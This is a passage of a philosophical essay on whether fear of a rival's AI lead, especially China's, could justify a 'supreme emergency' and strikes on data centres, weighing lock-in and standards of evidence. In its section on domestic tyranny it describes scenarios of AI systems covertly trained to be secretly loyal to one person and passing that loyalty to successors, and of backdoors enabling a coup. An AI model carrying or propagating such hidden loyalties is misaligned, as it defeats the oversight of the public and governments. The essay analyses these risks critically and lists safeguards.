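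Amodei worried that an autocrat with enough AI would no longer need human helpers. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar share that worry and add that strikes would achieve little, since machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could even get rid of the allies who had helped him take power, whereas dictators have usually had to keep rewarding such allies for their support.

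Revolts usually need secrecy while people find out who agrees with them, and AI surveillance could remove that secrecy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such surveillance could also catch bioterrorists or coup plotters, so a free country might build it for good reasons.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a regime could keep its goals from drifting when power passes to an heir. Unlike a dictator, software can be copied exactly, so a regime could store many copies of the AI systems that held its goals, have them check one another for errors, and restore any copy that had changed. Constitutions and scriptures already survive for centuries because people can copy them, but later readers give the same words new meanings. A stored AI could preserve the interpretation as well, because officials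 could ask it what the founders would have wanted in a new case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that an institution built this way could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a state with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent outsiders from challenging it by forcibly stopping every other AI programme, making its dominance permanent. It might also pull away without force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a toy model in which an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t^n), and one country is one unit of time ahead of another on the same path.

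- If n = 1, growth is exponential, and the leader's economy is always e times as large as the follower's, or about 2.7 times.
- If n = 2, growth itself speeds up. The leader's economy is e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

Growth in this model speeds up over time, so a follower that grows exactly as the leader did at the same stage still falls further and further behind. Nobody knows whether real growth would speed up like this, or for how long.

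### Without hope of freedom

Primoratz reserves his highest class of harms for extermination and expulsion because of their "enormity and finality". He ranks enslavement lower, partly because enslaved people can hope to be freed. The Messenians gained their freedom after three centuries, which a locked-in regime would have made impossible.

His other reason, that people would prefer enslavement to extermination, would still apply. But almost everyone would also prefer expulsion to extermination, and Primoratz still counts expulsion as a moral disaster. He does so even though expulsion is sometimes reversed, as when the Chechens, whom Stalin deported in 1944, began returning in large numbers in 1957. If expulsion counts as a moral disaster, it is hard to see why permanent enslavement would not.

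The whole argument runs as follows:

1. A harm belongs in the highest class if it destroys a people's common life and leaves them no real prospect of recovering it.
2. Enslavement destroys a people's common life for as long as it lasts.
3. Lock-in would leave an enslaved people with no real prospect of freedom.
4. Locked-in enslavement therefore belongs in the highest class.
5. A rival with a decisive lead in AI would enslave other peoples and lock in its rule.
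6. The prospect of such a lead is therefore severe enough for a supreme emergency.

Primoratz does not state the first premise. It best explains his list, but he could reject it by insisting that expulsion qualifies because of the accompanying violence. The second is an exaggeration, because enslaved peoples have kept languages, religions and songs, and the Messenians still identified as Messenians after three centuries. The third is a technical forecast. The fifth is the weakest when the rival is China. Judging by its record, China would rule as it does in Hong Kong or, at worst, Xinjiang, and it has shown little sign of wanting to govern distant countries.

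Walzer defended the American occupation of Japan partly on the grounds that the Japanese could later repeal what it had imposed. This supports the argument, because a locked-in constitution would fail that test even if every article in it were good.

Still, a tolerable loss does not become terrible just because it is permanent, though permanence does make a terrible loss worse. After 1066 William the Conqueror and his followers took almost all the great estates in England, and the old English nobility never recovered them. Yet nobody in England feels conquered today, because the two groups slowly became one people. An advocate can reply that lock-in would prevent this kind of mixing, since the rulers' goals would never soften. That is a fair answer, but it means that long rule is not enough for an emergency, and that the rule must also be harsh from the start and stay harsh.

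The argument also depends on who would suffer from the permanence. A woman who died a slave in Jamaica in 1750 gained nothing from abolition there in the 1830s, so for her slavery was already as permanent as it could be. Lock-in would add a loss to her people, or to individuals who are not yet born. Walzer cares about the loss to a people, because he sees a political community as a partnership across generations. Counting unborn individuals instead produces much larger numbers and leads to much stranger conclusions about what governments may do.

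### A regime nobody has seen

Rulers have claimed permanence before. The First Emperor of China, who unified the country in 221 BC, planned for his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it collapsed within fifteen years. The later regimes that seemed most secure to their subjects were often weaker than they appeared. In 1980, many people expected the Soviet Union to outlive them, but it dissolved in 1991.

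The people who worry most about lock-in admit that they know little about it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The philosopher William MacAskill made the lock-in of values a central concern of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he writes that he is not confident the events that would cause it will happen. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place in 2100.

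Much of the lock-in MacAskill describes involves no tyrant. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists the settlement of space and the design of new kinds of beings alongside a global concentration of power. The economist Robin Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill's book treats two different processes as one. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid any change, or competition could gradually settle on whatever values are fittest. Only the takeover is a threat from an enemy, so a high estimate of the chance of lock-in in general should not be used as the estimate for lock-in by China.

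On Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his guess of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more, an outcome close to the one feared here. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about a 1 in 2,000 chance per decade. He made the guess long before today's AI existed, and anyone who expects superintelligence soon would put far more of the risk in the next few decades. Caplan also told readers that if his chapter made them fear for their future, they were taking him too seriously.

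Others expect AI to weaken dictators. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states rely on fear and loyalty, which autonomous AI agents don't feel. Such a state could end up with AI it cannot discipline and a growing number of citizens who have lost their jobs and have no reason to support it. This argument depends on governments failing to control their AI, whereas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's requires somebody to learn to control it. If nobody does, Chinese rule will not be permanent, but a world full of uncontrolled AI would be dangerous.

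An advocate can rightly answer that all the regimes that fell did so without advanced AI, and that because nobody can observe permanence in advance, a government that waits for proof will get it only when resistance is useless. But outsiders could observe the steps that would have to come first, such as whether a state was replacing its soldiers and police with machines, and whether its engineers could keep an AI system's goals fixed through many generations of upgrades. China's armed forces still have about two million people. Rule would be permanent only if all four routes out of tyranny were closed, and today each is at least partly open.

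### One chance in a billion

Someone who counts future individuals may think the stakes are so large that these doubts don't matter. Suppose that 100 trillion people are still to be born and that lock-in would ruin all their lives. A measure with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it would then rescue 100,000 people on average. By that arithmetic, a government that killed 50,000 civilians to carry out the measure would still do more good than harm, and if even more people are still to be born, a smaller chance would be enough.

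Counting all future generations would justify breaking any moral limit. It would also extend Walzer's exemption to more occasions. Coady warned that if more groups could claim the exemption, it would become less rare and "the currency of supreme emergency" would be devalued. Extending it to more occasions would have much the same effect.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines a "grand challenge" as a development where people's decisions could change the expected value of the whole future by at least 0.1 per cent. Its candidates include engineered pandemics, swarms of armed drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, AI takeover, lock-in, and a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 per cent of all resources. This threshold is a reasonable way to decide what deserves attention, but if it also determined when a state may kill civilians, the world would be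 in several supreme emergencies at once.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine what anyone should do, because if a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing lock-in counts, the same chance of causing it must count too. A state that destroyed its only serious competitor in AI would remove the outside rival that Caplan thought would keep totalitarians from lasting, and its own next government might take advantage of that. Caplan similarly feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the reason for creating a world government, and that it would be a worse catastrophe than those it was meant to prevent.

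A defender of the finality argument can use finality to help decide what kind of harm locked-in enslavement is, as with extermination, without multiplying by the number of people who will ever live. Governments would still need strong reasons to think that the harm was likely and that nothing else would prevent it. This keeps the exemption rare, but it also means the defender cannot use the size of the future to excuse weak evidence.

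### Tyrants at home

Lock-in could happen under a ruler from any country, not only China. Forethought says that its analysis does not depend on a state's political system, and that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Since a country with a large enough lead might dominate all others, whoever seized power there could in effect rule the world. Forethought identifies the United States as the country at the frontier now and China as one that might be there in future.

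One of its scenarios begins with rising tension between two great powers. Military officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry because of the rival. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. In another scenario, the head of an AI company tells the systems that now do his employees' work to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, until one generation is running the army's weapons.

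*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls a sudden seizure of this kind a "snap coup" and adds that an engineer or a foreign hacker could cause one by planting a backdoor in the system. So a country that wins the race could still lose its government to a coup in the same year.

Advocates of the race can fairly reply that the risks are not equal. A would-be dictator in the United States would have to get past courts, elections, several competing AI companies and a free press, while the CCP already rules without such checks. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives a partial answer based on present-day AI systems. It compared systems across different kinds of regime and found that the features that enable authoritarian practices "do not map neatly to regime type". These features include merged data stores, joint civilian and military systems, and gaps in oversight. But they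 are ways for officials to escape accountability, which falls far short of permanent dictatorship, and democracies have often corrected such abuses. The study therefore weakens the claim that only autocracies have this problem, but it does not show that the danger is equally great everywhere.

Even if the Chinese risk is much greater, the American one can be reduced by less drastic measures. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that no one person command enough of these systems to stage a coup. It also advises against centralising AI development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A Manhattan Project for AGI, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024, could easily become such a project. A government that feared permanent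 tyranny above everything else would think hard before building systems that could make it possible at home, and would take these precautions long before it considered bombing another country.

China's leaders also have an interest in preventing coups. A Chinese general or company head with a secretly loyal AI could overthrow the CCP as easily as an American one could overthrow Congress. Forethought thinks that even the most powerful leaders would want strong protections against coups if they did not know who would end up in control. The two governments could therefore negotiate over such protections even if neither trusts the other's intentions abroad.

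### Whose loss would it be?

People who write about lock-in are usually concerned with humanity as a whole, whereas Walzer's doctrine lets leaders do terrible things to outsiders to save their own political community, though they bear guilt for it. If a locked-in Chinese regime would deprive all of humanity of its future, it would deprive the Chinese of theirs too. Any Chinese civilians an American government killed to prevent this would be among the people it claimed to be saving, which makes it hard to treat the case as one nation defending itself against another.

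The obvious reply is that humanity consists of communities, so a loss to all of them includes a loss to each. Walzer describes the end of a community as the greatest loss imaginable "except for the destruction of humanity itself". It would be strange if a danger stopped being an emergency once it threatened everybody.

The reply works only if the communities are lost. Suppose China permanently claimed most of the solar system's resources, while Americans went on living in their own country under their own laws. For a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the far future, this could be one of the worst events in history, because it would determine what most of the future contained. Walzer's doctrine would not cover it, since Americans would still have their institutions and could pass them on to their children.

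The disagreement is therefore about what the supreme emergency exemption is meant to protect. A longtermist wants to protect humanity's ability to choose its own future. That ability may matter more than the survival of any one state, but it belongs to no particular state, and no state has obvious authority to kill to protect it. Anyone who wants an exemption for that purpose needs a new doctrine that explains who may invoke it.

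### Severity and timing

Lock-in affects whether a threat meets the severity condition in one kind of case. If a government intended to enslave another people and could make the enslavement permanent, the threat ought to count as a moral disaster even by Primoratz's strict standard. Walzer had already put enslavement beside extermination, so for him permanence strengthens an already strong case. Permanent loss of self-government would also be more serious than what Estonia suffered, though it would still be hard to call it enslavement if people kept their property, families and customs. Permanence makes no difference when a state loses only its primacy. Britain, for example, can live quite well without ever regaining its empire.

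Lock-in does not change the imminence condition, because how long a harm would last is separate from how soon it would begin. Irreversibility does give a state more reason to use its last chance to act, which is the idea behind the last-window reading. But that reading still requires establishing when the last chance is, and lock-in doesn't establish that.

Lock-in adds another stage to the forecast, after conquest. To make his rule permanent, a conqueror would have to automate his army, police and civil service, and learn to keep his AI's goals fixed. Until then, his soldiers could mutiny or his successors could choose to govern differently. A decisive advantage in weapons might protect him from foreign armies during that time, so outsiders could not count on being able to reverse the conquest. But the conquest would not yet be permanent, and permanence was the reason for treating it as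 comparable to extermination.

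## How strong must the evidence about a rival be?

The emergency argument depends on a chain of forecasts about China, and nobody can know that they will come true. Walzer and Primoratz disagree about how sure of them a government must be before it does something terrible to innocent people.

### The wager

Walzer thinks leaders in a supreme emergency can't be certain, and can't calculate probabilities either, because nobody has a method for it. He therefore lets them "wager" the "determinate crime" of killing civilians against the "immeasurable evil" that will otherwise follow.

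The word "wager" recalls Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that it is reasonable to bet on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake, however small the chance of winning. Similarly, if nothing can outweigh an immeasurable evil, no probability of it is too small to act on. Walzer obviously does not want this result, and he requires the danger to be imminent, which rules out most remote possibilities. But a leader who believes the danger is imminent cannot use the wager to decide how much doubt should rule out acting.

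Primoratz objects that Walzer gives full weight to the enormity of the threat but too little to that of the means. The measure will certainly kill civilians, while the disaster it is meant to avert is only possible. He therefore requires the reasons for believing that the measure will work, and that nothing else will, to be "very strong indeed". He gives no figure and doesn't say separately how sure the leader must be of the danger itself. The same standard presumably applies, since a measure can't be the only way to avert a disaster that isn't coming.

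This standard could be very hard on the victims. A people facing certain extermination would have to give up their only plan for survival if it meant killing civilians and had just a one in ten chance of working. It does not trouble Primoratz that Churchill's government would have failed his test, since he calls the British bombing of German cities an "utterly indefensible and unmitigated atrocity".

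### Should the standard rise with the harm?

Courts require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A judge can settle a dispute over a debt by deciding which side is more likely to be right, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, because it may send an innocent person to prison. By the same reasoning, a government could fund AI research on a hunch, but it would need better evidence to sabotage a foreign laboratory, better still to bomb one with engineers inside, and near certainty to kill civilians deliberately.

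A defender of Walzer can answer that when the survival of a people is at stake, a government should act on weaker evidence than a court would accept. Manufacturers use similar reasoning when they make smoke alarms so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm.

Suppose a measure will certainly kill *H* innocent people, and would save *D* people if the danger is real. Someone who only counts lives will act whenever the probability of the danger is greater than *H*/*D*. If the measure kills 50,000 people and could save 50 million, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. If it kills 5 million and could save the same number, the threshold is 10 per cent. So even a strict consequentialist needs stronger evidence for a more harmful measure, though the threshold can still be extremely low. Walzer and Primoratz both think that civilians have rights that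 this calculation leaves out. They would put the threshold well above *H*/*D*, although neither can say how far above.

Another reason for a high standard does not depend on rights. Unlike the family with the smoke alarm, the government would not suffer from its own false alarms. It would also be estimating the danger itself, while frightened. If the threshold were 0.1 per cent, a tiny error in the estimate would decide whether 50,000 people died, and nobody can estimate a foreign government's intentions that precisely. A threshold near certainty is much less sensitive to such errors. The standard should therefore rise steeply with the harm to innocent people, even though a government that follows it will sometimes fail to prevent a real disaster.

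### Last resort, publicity and a worse disaster

Orend, who thinks killing civilians in a supreme emergency is wrong but excusable, offers five rules of thumb for a state that faces one. The state should treat extreme measures as a last resort, publicly declare its intentions, appeal to other countries for help, act only to survive, and have a reasonable chance of success. His main reason for the rule of last resort is that leaders may be mistaken about whether they are in an emergency.

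Sandin finds the rules less useful than they look. The rule of last resort cannot help a state already in a supreme emergency, because a state that still has other options is not yet in one. Publicity can make matters worse, because people who learn what is about to happen to them may hide or flee. He grants that the rules make sense as ways to avoid an emergency. A government still assessing its evidence would use them for that purpose.

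Publicity also lets other people check the evidence. In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, so other governments could judge for themselves. An American ambassador who wanted to prove that China was about to complete a superintelligence would have no such photograph. He might have intercepted messages to show, but publishing them would reveal to China how the United States had obtained them. This is a real difficulty, but a government with poor evidence would use the same excuse to keep it secret.

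Sandin's remarks on the chance of success support Primoratz. From a purely selfish point of view, a community facing destruction should try anything, however unlikely it is to work. Only morality forbids it from exposing others to great danger to reduce its own slightly.

Sandin also considers Walzer's condition that an emergency measure must not cause an even worse disaster. He asks how leaders could know that it won't. Before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. They were right, but fear and haste make such calculations less reliable. A leader who wanted to bomb Chinese data centres would need strong evidence that the attack would not lead to nuclear war, as well as strong evidence about the threat from China.

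### Illustration 1: multiplying the links

The numbers in this example are invented, and are meant only to show how doubts about separate steps combine. Each is the probability that a step happens if all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Doubtful analyst | Alarmed analyst |
|---|---|---|
| China reaches superintelligence first | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Its lead becomes a decisive advantage | 0.3 | 0.8 |
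| Its government uses the advantage to subjugate other peoples | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Their loss is of the gravest kind | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All four | about 1.4% | about 41% |

The doubtful analyst thinks each of the first three steps is unlikely but far from impossible. Multiplying his estimates gives a 1 in 74 chance of disaster. That is still a serious risk, since few people would board an aircraft that had the same chance of crashing. It would justify heavy spending on research and security, extensive spying, and patient negotiation with China, but it would not justify killing anyone, because a government that killed on such evidence would be wrong 73 times out of 74. If a strike had even a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, it would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one.

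A 41 per cent chance of disaster, as the alarmed analyst estimates, would be among the worst risks any government has faced. It could justify almost any lawful measure, however expensive, and perhaps sabotage that killed nobody. But the analyst still thinks the disaster will probably not happen, so he could hardly claim to have the very strong reasons Primoratz demands. Walzer might allow the wager if the danger were also imminent.

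The requirement that a strike be necessary lowers the figure again. Suppose the 41 per cent leaves out the effect of ordinary countermeasures, that these have an even chance of averting the danger, and that a strike has an even chance of working where they fail. The chance that the strike averts a danger the countermeasures would not have averted is then 0.41 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 10 per cent. About nine in ten such strikes would kill people without saving anyone. To be 90 per cent sure of the four steps alone, an analyst would have to be more than 97 per cent sure of each.

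Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make a danger look smaller than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears the first hurdle has shown that he is stronger than people thought, which should raise the estimate of his chances at the second. Similarly, a China capable of reaching superintelligence first might also be unusually capable of exploiting it, and an analyst who forgets this will choose numbers that are too low for the later steps. The table also includes only one route to disaster. Others would have to be added, such as the possibility that China comes second and still overwhelms a smaller neighbour.

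### Illustration 2: reading a warning sign

Suppose analysts put the chance of a real danger from a hidden Chinese project at 10 per cent. They then observe a warning sign that appears in 80 per cent of cases in which the danger is real and in 20 per cent of cases in which it is not. The danger is now about 31 per cent likely, though it is easy to conclude that the figure is 80 per cent.

In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 100, and 80 of those would show the sign. There would be no danger in the other 900, but 180 of those would show the sign too. So 260 situations would show the sign, and the danger would be real in only 80 of them. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are so many more harmless situations. If the analysts had started from the 1.4 per cent probability in the first illustration, the same sign would have raised it only to about 5 per cent.

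In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. If Chinese engineers stopped publishing about AI, somebody in Washington would probably draw a similar conclusion, but silence would be a much weaker sign than it was for fission, because AI companies also keep their methods secret from commercial rivals, as several American ones do. If silence appeared in 60 per cent of the harmless cases instead of 20, the chance that the danger was real would be about 13 per cent.

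Further signs help if they are independent. A second sign as good as the first would raise the probability from 31 per cent to 64 per cent, and a third would raise it to 88 per cent. But if the second sign is a report from another agency that heard the same rumour, the probability should stay at 31 per cent.

### How far behind is China?

Published comparisons of American and Chinese AI are relevant to only the first step in the chain, and they put the United States ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Press reports in September 2026 still cited Epoch as saying that the United States led by several months.

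In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that American AI "dominates". His department had an interest in selling American products, just as companies that want lighter regulation have an interest in describing the lead as fragile. The results may still be accurate, but they are a year old, and DeepSeek has released newer models.

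The number of months between two models is also a poor guide to how much their capabilities differ. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months or so, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. Whether that matters depends on how the model is used. A bank might hardly notice the difference, but it could be important in a contest between cyber attackers and defenders.

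A larger weakness of all such comparisons is that testers can only test the models they can get. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and examine them. But outsiders cannot examine a model that a company or an army keeps private. American companies also hold back models, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the published one.

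A model's test scores are weak evidence of how much computing power its country has. A country might be seven months behind today but have a huge cluster of chips due to start running next spring. Or it might have an excellent model but too few chips to train the next one or run many copies. American officials can count the chips that companies sell to China legally, but they can only estimate the number smuggled in.

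Theft could make any measurement of the gap obsolete. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, the gap in available models would close immediately. But China might still be unable to build that model's successor, so a test showing the two countries level could overstate China's position. Training a model on the answers of a rival's model can mislead testers in the same way.

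The evidence is good enough to doubt that China leads in publicly known AI. It doesn't suggest that China is secretly ahead, but it is too thin to rule that out.

### Three rivals that looked stronger than they were

In 1939 there were good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the previous December. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in August reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was working at the Berlin institute where scientists were studying uranium. All of this was true, and it was the best evidence available.

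The evidence then went out of date. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Germany settled for a modest project to build a reactor. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project two months later. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale bomb programme, but the Americans were not convinced. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was also in charge of finding out how far the Germans had got, which gave him a conflict of interest, even though his investigators seem to have done honest work. They established in November 1944 that Germany was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he knew that there was no German bomb to fear, but nearly all the other physicists stayed.

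Innocent people had already died because of the overestimate of Germany's progress toward a bomb. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs, with London's approval, sank a ferry carrying heavy water, a reactor material, to Germany, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. The planners foresaw such deaths but did not intend them, so they did not need Walzer's exemption. Their justification still depended on the belief that the cargo mattered, when Germany was nowhere near a bomb with or without it.

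Politics played a larger part in the fear of a missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, generally gave higher estimates than the Army and the Navy. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from spy flights, but he did not want to reveal what the flights had found.

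As late as June 1961, American intelligence agencies thought that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. In September, after studying new satellite photographs, they reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had more. Nearly everyone who spoke publicly about the supposed Soviet lead gained from the exaggeration, including Khrushchev, who could frighten the United States with missiles he did not have. Chinese AI companies that advertise their models to investors have a similar reason to look strong.

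Iraq was a different kind of failure, because the mistake persisted even after professionals had studied the evidence closely. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. An important piece of evidence was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about the subject, correctly thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Much of the evidence for mobile germ laboratories came from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

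Publicity did expose part of the error before the invasion. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council in February 2003. The following month, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November and had found no stockpiles. The United States invaded anyway on 20 March, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years that followed. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

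A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments before the war. It found no evidence that politicians had forced analysts to change their conclusions. The analysts had assumed that Saddam was hiding weapons and interpreted each new piece of evidence accordingly, so evidence that looked independent partly reflected the same assumption. In terms of the second illustration, they started with a prior far above 10 per cent. They had some excuse, because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake.

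In the case of Iraq, the evidence for alternatives to war was better than the evidence for the weapons. In *Arguing About War*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Walzer (2004) said that by 2002 there were good reasons to think that inspections, the embargo and the no-fly zones were working against weapons of mass destruction, though he conceded that they had worked less well against conventional arms. He called the war unnecessary and "if unnecessary, then unjust". He also said that a state whose rival is developing new technologies can develop its own.

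These errors are famous, so they can't show how often governments overestimate their rivals. Governments also underestimate them. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. A frightened government can always cite that mistake, and its critics can cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the invasion was a catastrophe for Iraqis, whereas the Soviet test killed nobody.

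### Deciding in advance what would count

Jacob Stokes, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed that the US government settle the standard of evidence for AI before it needs one. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026). At an online event a week after its release on 27 August, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first. These measures might include espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, possibly before China had AGI.

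The published recommendations are more cautious than the headlines about them. CNAS recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, run an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene", and hold talks with China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes described strikes as the most dangerous option and the one with "the most escalation risk".

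Within about a week, retellings had turned an assumption made for the sake of argument into a prediction. CNAS stipulated a world in which AGI was imminent or already existed, and made no judgment about whether it will emerge. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that Stokes assumed AGI was inevitable, and TechRadar took him to be suggesting the same. In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in a state newspaper, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that such ideas might become official policy. A Chinese analyst looking for signs of hostile American intent could now count this talk as one, even though it came from a think tank with no control over military forces.

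An advantage of Stokes's proposal is that officials who had written down in 2026 what would justify a strike would find it harder to lower the standard in a panic. Similarly, medical researchers often have to declare before a trial what result would count as success, because otherwise they are tempted to find success in whatever happens. In writing down the standard, officials would also discover what they don't know.

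The evidence would be hard to find. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and CNAS acknowledges that its emergence might be "neither discrete nor observable". Even proof that China had AGI would not be enough to establish a supreme emergency, since CNAS, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, denies that AGI would automatically bring dominance. The agencies would also need evidence for every later step in the chain, and most of that evidence would concern decisions that Chinese leaders have not yet made. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres because of how they might one day be used would be "the height of recklessness".

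There is also a risk that officials will treat a threshold as an obligation to strike. If they agreed that a training run of a certain size would justify a strike, a future president might feel bound to order one when China reached that size, whatever else was known. A written standard would be safer if it stated only what evidence a strike would require, without requiring a strike once that evidence existed. It should also demand sources that are independent of one another and a review by people with no stake in a programme.

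President George W. Bush applied something like this standard in 2007, four years after the invasion of Iraq. Israel showed his government photographs of a building in eastern Syria and asked him to bomb it. American agencies reported high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush declined to attack without a firmer judgment about weapons. Israel destroyed the building that September, and international inspectors later concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State overran the region, so if Israel had applied the same standard as Bush, the group might have captured a reactor.
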